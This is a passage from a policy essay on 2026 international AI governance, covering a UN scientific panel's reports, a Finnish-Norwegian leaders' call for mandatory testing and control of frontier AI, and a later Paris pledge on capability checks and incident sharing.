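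If the writers recommended mandatory testing, governments opposed to it would have a reason to dismiss the chapters on evidence too. They would do better to act as Pielke's honest broker and set out several options with the likely effects of each: no required tests, tests by the developer, or tests by an outside body with full access. Neither body's rules forbid this. It would take more work than listing findings, and the writers would have to admit where nobody knows what an option would do.

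The UN panel has already gone somewhat beyond presenting evidence. Its July report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It* treats a Global AI Fund, with the UN as facilitator, as the panel's proposed response to the concentration of AI in a few countries. Readers may suspect bias when a UN body sees promise in UN solutions, even if the solutions are good. The panel would be more convincing if it compared them with alternatives run by other organizations.

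The UN panel's one clear effect has been on the Safety Report, whose team took the panel into account when narrowing the 2026 edition. The panel's effect on governments is harder to trace. Its July report went to delegates at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, as the founding resolution intended, but that doesn't prove they acted on it.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On the day the panel released its brief, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an appeal to keep frontier AI under human control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an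 international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, including Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The launch list included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore but not the United States, China, Britain or France. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries and the Commission had joined by the next day.

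The leaders mention warnings from "leading scientists and executives" but name neither the UN panel nor the Safety Report. The brief is unlikely to have prompted the call, since both came out on the same day and the leaders must have agreed their text earlier. The leaders may have been influenced by the earlier reports, but also by the summer's incidents, which their text describes without naming any company.

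The proposed institution would need researchers to check companies' claims against their models and records. Bengio's writers can summarise published studies from their university offices, but verification takes permanent technical staff, secure computers and a right of access. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, neither of which was on the launch list, and the American delegate's statement in February suggests that the US government would refuse.

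A weaker agreement followed in Paris on 9 November, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged to check whether the most powerful models have dangerous abilities and to warn each other when something goes seriously wrong. The signatories could probably start most easily by sharing incident reports. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk, including American developers, to report serious incidents, so the Commission could share summaries with the other signatories as far as its confidentiality rules allow.
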